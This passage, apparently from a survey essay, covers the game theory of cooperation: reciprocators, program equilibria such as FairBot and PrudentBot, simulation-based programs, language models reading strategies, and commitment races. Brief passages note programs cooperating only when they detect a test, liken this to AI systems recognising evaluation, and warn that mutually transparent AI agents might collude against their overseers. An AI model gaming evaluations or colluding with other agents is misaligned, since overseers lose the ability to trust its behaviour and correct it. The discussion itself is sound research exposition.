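Suppose a player can give up 1 so that its partner gains 3. The reciprocator gives if 3 times its belief that the partner is also a reciprocator exceeds 1, which means it must be more than one-third confident. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues start this belief at 50% and divide the rest equally among the other types in the population. If the other types are a selfish one and an altruistic one that values everybody's payoff equally, each starts at 25%. The agent then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, weighting each type by how well it predicted the partner's action.

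Bob can draw very different conclusions from the same refusal. The next table shows his beliefs after Alice's first move if players act at random 2.5% of the time, the error rate in the main simulations.

| What happened | Reciprocator | Altruistic | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any moves | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Alice gives | 66% | 33% | under 1% |
| Alice refuses | 2% | 1% | 96% |
| Bob refuses by mistake, then Alice refuses | 66% | under 1% | 33% |

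In the last row, Bob realises that a reciprocator in Alice's position would have taken him for a selfish player, so he doesn't take her refusal as evidence that she isn't a reciprocator. To work this out, he needs to estimate what she believes about him, what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. The model avoids this endless chain by having each pair of players track the beliefs that anyone would form from the events both have seen.

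Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in randomly generated games whose costs, benefits and available actions varied. When pairs played at least three games together, it became the most common type in a simulated evolving population of ten. In matches of nine games, it did better than selfish players as long as the error rate was below 30%. It also succeeded when players met only once but could watch each other play with others. There it tolerated mistaken actions much better than mistaken observations, and selfish players took over once observers misperceived about 7.5% of actions.

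In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the reciprocator did better than tit for tat, win-stay-lose-shift and an extortion strategy under nearly all the conditions tested. The fixed cooperative strategies broke down at error rates above 10%, while the reciprocator remained the most successful at two to three times that rate.

The researchers argue that this solves the mimic problem, because players show they are reciprocators by reciprocating, and they can't fake that without doing it. They add that the agent could use a handshake or another visible sign to set its initial belief. A mimic that copied the sign would lose its advantage after defecting a few times.

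Once the agent is sure that a partner is an unconditional altruist, it stops giving weight to that partner's payoff and keeps its own money. Gauthier condemned Danielson's player for the same trait. When interactions are private, the agent is slow to identify altruists because they and reciprocators both cooperate at first. When everyone can watch, it can identify altruists by their generosity to players known to be selfish. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the agent a "parochial cooperator."

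The claim that nobody can fake reciprocal behaviour also has a limit, as a short calculation with the three types above shows. Suppose Alice alternates between giving and refusing, starting with giving, while Bob gives every time. Her first move raises his belief that she is a reciprocator from 50% to 66%. Each of the three types predicts one of her first two actions well and the other badly, so her refusal brings his belief back to 50%. Bob keeps giving because his belief never falls to one third. Alice averages 2.5 a round and Bob 0.5, whereas each would average 2 under full cooperation.

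Bob attributes half of Alice's moves to error because none of the types he considers would behave as she does. If his list included a player that alternates on purpose, a few more moves would expose her. But Bayes' rule only redistributes belief among the types already on his list, so Bob can't detect an exploiter whose strategy he has never conceived of until something makes him think of it (awareness growth, discussed later).

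## Programs that read each other before they cooperate

Bob could be deceived because he had to infer Alice's principle from her moves. A computer program can instead read its partner's source code, the instructions that the partner will run. In a program game, each player submits a program, each program receives the other's source code, and the two programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though others had studied similar games since the 1980s.

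### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program, called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies get 3 each, and a player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most 1, so two copies form a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also safe, because it never cooperates while its partner defects.

But CliqueBot won't cooperate with a program whose code differs at all from its own. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even adding a comment, which has no effect on what the program does, prevents cooperation. If a population is split equally among n versions of CliqueBot, its members average 1 + 2/n points, which is 2 for two versions and 1.2 for ten.

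Tennenholtz proved that in a two-player game, programs of this kind can sustain in equilibrium any average payoffs that the players can produce by choosing their moves independently, provided each player gets at least its security level. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, and so is extortion. Suppose Alice's program cooperates 40% of the time against one particular program, which always cooperates with hers, and defects against any other. If Bob submits that program, he averages 1.2 and Alice averages 4.2. He would get at most 1 by submitting a different one.

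### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that respond to what their partner will do, however its code is written. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as everything provable from these axioms is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

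When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent with the code. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 determines which outcome occurs. Under this theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.

Call the two FairBots F and G. Let A be the statement "F cooperates with G" and B the statement "G cooperates with F."

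1. If A has a proof, G will find it and cooperate, so B is true.
2. If B has a proof, F will find it and cooperate, so A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
4. All of this follows from the two programs' code, so Peano Arithmetic can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B."
6. F and G find the proof and cooperate.

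The theorem has a short proof, though it sounds like circular reasoning. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then P is true." (Logicians have a standard way to build sentences that refer to themselves.) If L has a proof, the system can also check that L has a proof, and together these give a proof of P. We assumed that P is true if it has a proof, so if L has a proof, P is true. This statement is L itself, so we have proved L. Since L has a proof, P follows.

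Two FairBots cooperate with each other because each cooperates exactly when it can prove that its partner will cooperate. If two programs instead cooperate unless they can prove that their partner will defect, the same argument with the two moves exchanged shows that they defect against each other, even though their rule sounds friendlier.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages, and to some extent if they use different axioms. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 points when defecting would have earned it 5.

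### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect those extra points. It cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and would defect against an agent that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but never with a defector, so it earns the same payoffs as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator.

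The second test needs a slightly stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. To prove that no such proof exists, PrudentBot needs the fact that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything. Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem), so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an axiom. Without this axiom, two PrudentBots wouldn't cooperate.

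PrudentBot also has to consider how its partner treats another program. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program of this logical kind can't tell FairBot from an unconditional cooperator if it considers only how each of them treats it. Once the program provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates in return, as the unconditional cooperator does.

One defence of PrudentBot's defection against unconditional cooperators uses the example of a cold virus. If you have a cold, you could stay at home to avoid infecting your friends. The virus could mutate and make you much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, whatever you do. This could be a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates unconditionally, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating. Negotiating might make sense if the virus could predict your behaviour and respond to it.

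The example is persuasive for viruses, which have no interests that most people care about, but less persuasive when the unconditional cooperator is a person or a program acting for one. In that case, Gauthier's complaint about Danielson's player also applies to PrudentBot.

No program does best against every partner, because for any program X, somebody could write another that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues also describe "TrollBot," which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with one that always defects.

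### Limiting the search

FairBot as described might search forever, because proofs can be of any length. Critch's version always finishes, because it considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that the other program will cooperate. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such programs cooperate with each other once k is large enough. This is surprising because a proof about one program would seem to contain a proof about the other, which would contain another proof about the first, and so on past any limit.

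Checking every possible text may take impossibly long. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and a limit of only 100 characters, there are about 10^170 texts.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked results about such programs with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. They also settled what happens when the limited FairBot meets the program that cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets 5, while the other program cooperates and gets 0.

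### Simulating the partner

If the partner is a large neural network, proving anything about its behaviour may be impossible, but running it is easy. A program could simulate its partner and copy its move. But two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the problem with a program that cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its partner playing against it and copies the simulated move.

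When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain stops with probability ε at every step. The program at the end of the chain cooperates, the one above it copies that move, and so on up to the actual players, so both cooperate every time. Each player sets off (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 19 if ε is 0.05.

Against a constant defector, the program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. The defector averages 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, so it gains 4ε over mutual defection, or 0.2 points when ε is 0.05. The program averages 1 − ε, slightly below its security level, whereas FairBot loses nothing to a defector.

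A more careful exploiter might cooperate only some of the time. If it cooperates with probability q, the program cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)q. The exploiter averages

3qc + 5(1 − q)c + (1 − q)(1 − c) = 3 − (1 − q)(2 − 4ε − (1 − ε)q).

The last bracket is smallest when q is 1, where it equals 1 − 3ε. If ε is at most 1/3, the bracket is never negative, so no value of q earns the exploiter more than the 3 points it would get by always cooperating.

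| Partner cooperates | Partner's average, ε = 0.05 | ε = 1/3 | ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1.20 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| half the time | 2.34 | 2.83 | 3.13 |
| 90% of the time | 2.91 | 2.99 | 3.05 |
| always | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The formula also applies to any more complicated partner that finishes running, uses its own random numbers, and can't distinguish a simulation from the real game. Such a program has the same overall probability of cooperating with Oesterheld's program in both.

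Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, except that it responds to the partner's simulated move instead of the partner's last move. Tit for tat needs the game to continue with probability at least 2/3, and the same requirement applies here to 1 − ε, the probability that the chain of simulations continues. He also shows that other strategies for repeated games can be turned into programs for a single round in the same way.

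People who choose different designs can still cooperate. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that his program and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that the pair is an equilibrium.

### Three or more players

Simulation is harder to stop with three players. Each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. If ε is below 1/2, that average is more than one, so the process may never end.

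A program that simulates only one partner, chosen at random, may not be able to tell who defected first. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a game in which all three players get 6 by cooperating. If one of two particular players defects alone, it gets 11. The other two players can reduce this to 5 only if both retaliate and the third player punishes the original defector. If the third player punishes the wrong player, the original defector still gets 11.

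Programs can simulate each other without running forever if they all receive the same list of random numbers. The position of the first number below a threshold ε determines how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have taken place. Each program simulates all the programs in those earlier rounds, using shortened versions of the list, and then responds to the whole history. The simulations must stop because each one has fewer earlier rounds to simulate. Programs can use this method to sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

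Without the shared list, a similar program still sustains more outcomes than Oesterheld's original, including full cooperation in the three-player game. But Cooper and colleagues proved that no simulation-based program can then sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. Which outcomes simulation-based programs can sustain without the list is still an open question.

### When the programs learn

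A proof or simulation shows what the partner's current code will do. If the partner learns between games, its code may change. FairBot can handle this by rereading the code before every game, as long as it always receives the code that will run.

Rereading doesn't stop a program from learning to be exploitable, even when it plays only with cooperators. Suppose two copies of Oesterheld's program can adjust ε, and each simulation slightly lowers the payoff of the copy that runs it. The copies earn 3 from the game whatever ε is, so each does slightly better by raising ε and simulating less. Once ε passes 1/3, a partner gains by defecting some of the time. At ε = 1/2, the partner's best strategy is to cooperate half the time, which earns the partner 3.125 and the program only 1.875.

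Two learners can therefore assure each other of future cooperation only if each checks the rule that updates the other's code. In this example, they could look for a line that keeps ε from exceeding 1/3 and for proof that no update can remove that line. Checking this is much harder if the updates depend on data the partner hasn't seen, and nothing in the code can stop its owner from replacing it.

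*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) reports early experiments on whether agents learn to cooperate when each can predict how its partner will play against it. To prevent endless mutual prediction, each agent had to ignore its prediction at least one time in a thousand. Naive learners always ended up defecting in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that also accounted for their partner's next learning step, using LOLA or a related method called SOS, reliably learned to cooperate. Some of their strategies resembled Oesterheld's program.

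The results were much worse in Chicken, where both agents sometimes ended up driving straight, as LOLA agents without this transparency also did. Hutter also found a simple game in which a LOLA learner exploits an SOS learner, even though two SOS learners do better than two LOLA learners. Owners choosing between these methods for their agents would then face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Transparency about current behaviour doesn't solve that dilemma, because the outcome depends on which learning method the other owner chose.

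### Private information and hidden behaviour

Even readable programs may act for owners who know things the code doesn't reveal. Suppose Alice and Bob dispute a prize of 100 points. They can fight, in which case each loses 10 points, or Bob can offer Alice a share. Alice wins a fight 70% of the time if she is strong and 30% if she is weak. Bob thinks the two are equally likely. A strong Alice expects 60 from fighting and a weak one 20, so Bob can offer 60 and keep 40, or offer 20 and risk a fight. He offers 20, because that earns him 80 if Alice is weak and 20 if she is strong, for an average of 50. Half the time Alice is strong, so they fight and lose 20 points between them.

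Alice could prove that she is strong, but she has no reason to, because Bob would then offer her only 60, which is what she gets by fighting. If they use programs, hers can withhold the proof until it has checked that his will respond by offering 70. A strong Alice then gains 10 points, and Bob's average rises from 50 to 55.

*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the theory of program equilibrium to programs that disclose private information on conditions like these, and identifies cases where the players can avoid this kind of waste. The results assume that a player can prove its private information, which isn't always possible. Without proof, a player's claim to be strong isn't informative, because it would make the same claim if it were weak.

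Cooperation is also at risk if a program can hide what it will do. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always switch to a program that makes any given move but looks the same to its partner. They proved that if both players can do this and each submits a single program, the only equilibrium outcomes are the pure equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only pure equilibrium is mutual defection.

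A player may test its partner on a set of inputs without seeing the partner's code, but a partner that recognises the tests can cooperate in all of them and defect in the real game. Oesterheld's program has the same weakness. It would always cooperate with a partner that cooperates only in simulations, and that partner would get a payoff of 5. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

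A program can also leave its decision to something outside its code, such as a remote server. FairBot then finds no proof that the program will cooperate, so it defects, which keeps it safe but may lose it a partner. Basing the decision on how an opponent would treat a different program can be riskier. Barasz and colleagues describe "JustBot," which cooperates with anyone who would cooperate with FairBot. An exploiter can recognise FairBot's exact code and cooperate with it alone. JustBot will then cooperate with the exploiter, which will defect.

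Players usually know something about each other but not everything. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of possible partners and the probability of each. One version of FairBot cooperates if the total probability of partners that would provably cooperate is high enough. It can cooperate without full access to its partner's code, but some defectors can now exploit it. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and in simulated evolving populations. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning, because AI agents assigned to check one another's work might use the same transparency to collude against the people overseeing them.

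### Language models as readers and writers of code

Attempts to have ordinary programs analyse each other's code have gone badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Large language models, AI systems that can read and write both code and ordinary text, make such analysis more practical.

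Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that used random numbers.

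If a model were right 88% of the time about cooperators and defectors alike, Gauthier's condition would favour conditional cooperators once they made up about a tenth of the population. But the strategies came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a reader. The test also didn't measure how a strategy treats a partner that retaliates.

In a further experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other. After every ten-round match, each agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The other agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents.

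In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Their programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, relying instead on the history of play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to model an evolving population. Either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mixture. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting point.

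Glass replaced code with strategies written in plain English. One player, the dictator, has 60 points and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. The dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the other player's strategy. Glass measured payoffs on a logarithmic scale, on which splitting the points gives each player 3.43 and keeping them gives the dictator 4.11 and the other player 0. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both texts and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against the others and against itself.

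The table shows six of them. The last two columns give each one's share of the population in the two stable outcomes Glass found when he modelled strong selection.

| Strategy | Total score | Share in outcome 1 | Share in outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with those who would share with it | 59.1 | 33% | 30% |
| Share with cooperators, but not unconditional ones | 59.0 | 33% | 1% |
| Treat others as they would treat an unconditional cooperator | 57.7 | under 1% | 19% |
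| Share with those who follow norms of reciprocity | 56.3 | 33% | under 1% |
| Always share | 48.1 | under 1% | 17% |
| Always take | 40.4 | under 1% | under 1% |

Conditional strategies did best, as they do among programs. In one of the two outcomes, strategies that punish unconditional cooperators helped eliminate them. About 80% of random starting mixtures led to this outcome. In the other, unconditional cooperators survived because other players retaliated against anyone who would exploit them. Defectors nearly disappeared in both, which bears on the dispute over PrudentBot because it shows that exploiting unconditional cooperators isn't the only way to keep defectors out.

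Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each agreed with at least 96% of the original model's 81 decisions. Some of the cooperation still depended on the model's judgment. When two players would each share only with someone who would share with them, their rules allowed both to share or both to take, and the model chose sharing. FairBot needs no judge in this case, because Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate. Glass's players also couldn't hide anything, since the model carried out whatever their texts said. An agent that only describes its strategy in plain English could write the same text and then do something else.

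## Agents that can be shown new considerations or new ideas of fairness

Readable code lets a program's owner make commitments that others can check. In Chicken, this favours whoever commits first. But an agent that commits early may overlook something important, and it can do badly if it then sticks to its plan. If the agent is willing to reconsider, an opponent can gain by giving it something new to think about.

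### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that care only about the consequences of their choices and not about how they got into their situation. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat, because giving in is then its best response. If two of these agents play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Bully had to keep daring until a learner adjusted, but an agent that reasons about its opponent gives way as soon as it learns of the commitment.

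The outcome depends on who learns of the other's commitment before making their own. If one driver commits to dare on Monday and the other does the same on Tuesday without having heard, both dare and each gets −10.

Agents like these would all benefit from thinking longer before they commit, but each gains by committing sooner. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish bullies. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they are dividing 10 points and one can use at most 6. The Nash solution gives each of them 5, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives 3.75 to the one with the limit and 6.25 to the other. If each uses the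 formula that gives it more, their demands add up to 11.25, and each sees the other as the bully. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems may be more prone to such disasters than people are, because a program can bind itself by altering its code.

There is no accepted solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a very capable AI could resist influence by making its own commitment before simulating its opponent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating. Another proposal imposes a fixed delay on every commitment, after which each side can confirm or withdraw it, but this could start a new race to confirm first.

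### Keeping to the original plan

An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen at the start, even if it later learns something that makes the plan look bad. The usual example is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on tails. Planning to pay is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after it sees tails and knows that paying will only lose it $100. An agent that decides afresh after seeing tails refuses, so it never gets the $10,000 on heads.

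An updateless agent can still learn and respond to what it sees. For example, it can plan to stop at red and go at green. But it always judges its plans by its prior, the probabilities it assigned before seeing any evidence.

Macé and colleagues show how this helps in Chicken. A predictor who knows exactly how Alice will respond moves first, and Alice sees his move before choosing her own. The table lists her four possible plans, with ε between 0 and 1 as before.

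| If he swerves, Alice will | If he dares, Alice will | The predictor's best move | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| dare | dare | swerve | 0 |
| dare | swerve | dare | −1 |
| swerve | dare | swerve | −ε |
| swerve | swerve | dare | −1 |

If Alice waits to see her opponent's move before deciding, she swerves whenever he dares, so he dares and she gets −1. If she is updateless, she plans to dare whatever he does, so he swerves. Agents therefore have a reason to become updateless as early as possible. Kokotajlo likens becoming updateless to making many commitments at once.

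### A driver Alice had not thought of

Suppose that some predictors dare no matter what Alice plans. Macé and colleagues call them "crazy," but they could have unusual preferences or be committed to an idea of fairness that Alice has never considered. Let p be Alice's prior probability of meeting one. As described earlier, planning to dare is worth −10p and planning to swerve is worth −1, so swerving is better when p is above 1/10.

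This threshold applies to her prior, not to what she believes after seeing the predictor's move. Suppose p is 5%. An ordinary predictor would swerve against her plan to dare, so if she sees a dare, she knows she is facing the other type. An updateless Alice still dares and crashes. Her plan averages −0.5, better than −1, because it makes the 95% of predictors that are ordinary swerve.

In the main example, Alice thinks of such drivers only when she sees a predictor dare. Bayes' rule can't handle this kind of change, called awareness growth, because if she was already certain that the predictor was ordinary, the rule leaves her certain.

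Macé and colleagues suggest that Alice should adopt the prior she now thinks she should have had at the outset, but they leave open how she should choose it. If she gives every type of driver equal weight, p is 1/2. She could instead consider what kinds of driver an evolutionary process would tend to produce. Under a popular principle called reverse Bayesianism, she would keep the ratios between her old probabilities, but the principle doesn't determine the probability of the new possibility. Critics argue that a discovery can also be evidence about the old possibilities, in which case the ratios should change.

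If Alice settles on a p above 1/10, an ordinary predictor can dare and make her swerve. He hasn't lied to her or changed her payoffs, and drivers who always dare may really exist.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable in this way if two conditions hold for some priors and some type of adversary:

- The adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new.
- Against that adversary, the policies that the agent now considers best earn it less than its earlier best policies would have, judged by its new view.

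Alice meets both conditions. Against an ordinary predictor, swerving gets her −1 and her original plan would have got her 0.

### Two ways of being open-minded

Alice could avoid this exploitation by ignoring the discovery and keeping to her plan. But this closed-minded policy makes her crash into every driver who always dares. The policy can also leave an agent without a plan, for example if the agent discovers a rule that makes its intended action impossible.

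Macé and colleagues define two open-minded alternatives. Under the optimal policy, the agent revises its prior and considers only the plans that fit what it has already done. It follows the one that looks best from the outset under the revised prior. Under the unexploitable policy, the agent does the same unless changing its plan would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps its old plan. The table shows what each policy gives Alice if her revised p is 1/2.

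| Policy | What she does after a dare | Against an ordinary predictor | Against one who always dares | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unexploitable | dares | 0 | −10 | −5 |

When p is above 1/10, swerving is the only optimal choice and daring is the only unexploitable one, so no policy is both. The model leaves out randomised policies, which reduce the conflict, as a later calculation shows. The two goals conflict when an adversary can trigger a discovery that changes the agent's plan in the adversary's favour, and the new plan is better on average but worse in the cases the adversary causes.

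Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal policy because they think the unexploitable one "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation." It can require Alice to follow a plan that is worse under a prior she accepts. If she had known about both types from the start, she would have planned to swerve, and ordinary predictors would have taken advantage of that too. Learning about both types late leaves her no worse off. Defenders of the optimal policy add that it makes thinking less dangerous, because others can influence her only by telling her things she would have wanted to know from the start.

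But how well the optimal policy does depends on how accurate the revised prior is. Suppose only 2% of drivers always dare and the rest are ordinary predictors, but Alice gives both types equal weight. She swerves and gets −1, when daring would have averaged −0.2, and the predictors gain from her mistake.

The argument for the unexploitable policy is that Alice's behaviour can affect how many of the drivers she meets always dare. Suppose 4% of drivers always dare, and another 16% would commit to always daring only if they expected drivers like Alice to swerve. If she counts all 20% as fixed, daring seems to be worth −2 on average, so she swerves and gets −1. But if the 16% know that she will dare, they don't commit, and she averages −0.4 by daring.

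A comment on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* distinguishes natural boulders from agents that turn themselves into boulders because they expect others to swerve. The commenter would swerve only for the natural ones. To follow this rule, Alice would need to know why the other driver always dares, and she might also meet a driver who was made that way and sent by somebody else. If the 16% have already committed irrevocably, daring loses her 2 points on average, and she gains from it only if it discourages others later.

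Another objection is that open-minded agents would still face a race. If agents revise their priors when they see something they had never thought of, others have an incentive to be the first to do something unheard-of. An agent that has already considered many strange opponents is harder to influence, because it has less to revise. It can also reserve some probability for possibilities it hasn't thought of, which may keep it from making rash commitments. But when a specific new possibility occurs to it, it still has to decide whether to revise its plan.

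### When the prior is wrong

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) has to be able to revise its prior, because otherwise it may never learn. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. After 100 weeks, the agent has paid $10,000 and keeps paying, because its prior gives the coin an even chance of having landed heads, in which case it would have received $10,000 a week.

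A realistic agent also needs a broad prior because it has to find out what kind of world it is in, but a broad prior includes many strange worlds. Demski imagines an agent that initially gave a 50% chance to being born in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose overall plan is to decide afresh after each new piece of evidence. An updateless agent with this prior would refuse to pay in an ordinary counterfactual mugging on Earth, because it would follow the plan that earns the lizards' rewards even though the lizards don't exist.

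One remedy is to make the agent updateless only about recent evidence. It judges its plans by a prior that includes everything it learned up to some earlier date, and it keeps moving that date forward. Such an agent pays the predictor for a while and eventually stops. The standard objection is that it would want to rewrite itself to be fully updateless. Demski replies that this objection assumes the agent trusts its prior. He compares the agent to an AI that should use humans' prior but isn't sure which of two priors that is. The AI's designers would want it to find out rather than stay committed to an even split between the two. In a comment on the essay, one of the originators of open-minded updatelessness writes that a prior can change because the agent becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on the principles for setting priors.

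More sceptical critics think that no version of updatelessness can escape a trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on information can respond better to its situation, but it also lets others steer it by controlling that information. It can't learn everything first and then decide what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. It has to decide in advance, using its prior, and agents with different priors may choose incompatible commitments. On this view, an open-minded agent still has to choose which commitments to leave open, and it can choose badly.

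### Offering somebody a new idea of fairness

An exploiter can also try to change what his target thinks is fair. Suppose two business partners have made $100, and one put in 70% of the money while the other did 70% of the work. The investor argues that shares should follow investment, which gives him $70. The worker could argue just as well that shares should follow labour. A partner who has never thought about the question and adopts whatever principle the other suggests ends up with $30. Agents that copy other agents' principles can protect themselves by checking whether those agents really follow them. That check doesn't help here, because the partner who suggests the principle may apply it sincerely in all his dealings.

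An agent that refuses to consider new ideas of fairness may reject one that is right, or at least sincerely held. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a rule for a player who can't tell whether the other side is sincere. His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each player 2, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The players play four rounds and can read each other's source code, so they can make binding agreements.

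If both players cooperate in all four rounds, each gets 12. If both defect in all four, each gets 8. Suppose the second player offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, as long as the first player cooperates in all four. The first player would get 9 and the second 14. Accepting earns the first player one point more than mutual defection, but if others know it will accept, they won't offer it anything better.

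Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other player also does worse than it would have under a fair one. The table applies this rule to a first player who thinks 12 each is fair.

| First player gets | Second player gets | Does the first player accept? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | yes |
| 11 | 13 | no |
| 10 | 11 | yes |
| 9 | 14 | no |

Suppose the second player sincerely believes that it would be fair for the first player to get 11 and for itself to get 13. (These figures are approximate, since the second player can get at most 12.7 when the first gets 11.) The players can still settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. Each thinks the other is being unreasonable, but both do better than the 8 they would each get without a deal. The second player has no reason to fake its belief, because doing so would get it 11 instead of 12.

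The penalty has to take the other player's alternatives into account. When a buyer pushes for an unfairly low price, the seller might respond by selling only half as many goods, but the buyer loses nothing if he can get the same offer from another seller. The rule also assumes that the player already has some idea of a fair outcome.

### Refusing some of the time

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a version of the rule for the ultimatum game, in which a proposer makes a responder a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose they are dividing 10 points and the responder thinks 5 each is fair. If the proposer claims 7, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/7. The proposer then averages just under 5 points, so he gains nothing by claiming 7. The responder should also choose the probabilities so that larger claims earn the proposer slightly less on average than smaller ones. In the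 table below, each extra point claimed lowers the proposer's average by 0.1.

| Proposer claims | Responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | always | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 82% of the time | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 69% | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 59% | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 51% | 4.6 | 0.5 |

A responder who refused every claim above 5 would also deter exploiters, but would lose the whole 10 points over a claim of 5.01. With the probabilistic rule, such a claim succeeds more than 99% of the time. People in experiments behave somewhat similarly. According to *Ultimatum Game*, they almost always accept $5 and are more likely to refuse the less they are offered. They are also far more likely to accept $2 if they know the proposer couldn't have offered more.

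The rule works only if proposers can predict it and respond to it. Suppose some proposers will claim 7 whatever the responder does, and the rest will choose the claim that earns them the most given the responder's rule. A responder who accepts every claim up to 7 gets 3 from every proposer. One who follows the table gets about 2.1 from the stubborn proposers and 5 from the others, so following the table is better on average unless more than about 68% of proposers are stubborn. As in Alice's case, how firm to be depends on how many opponents won't change their behavior.

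Alice could use the same device. Suppose she answers a dare by daring slightly more than 10% of the time, and the predictor knows this probability but can't foresee her choice. An ordinary predictor would average slightly less than −1 by daring, so he swerves and she gets 0. Against a driver who always dares, she averages about −1.9, much better than the −10 from daring every time. The earlier trick can't exploit this plan, and the plan beats swerving when p is below about 53%. Above that, swerving is best again, and the conflict between optimality and unexploitability returns.

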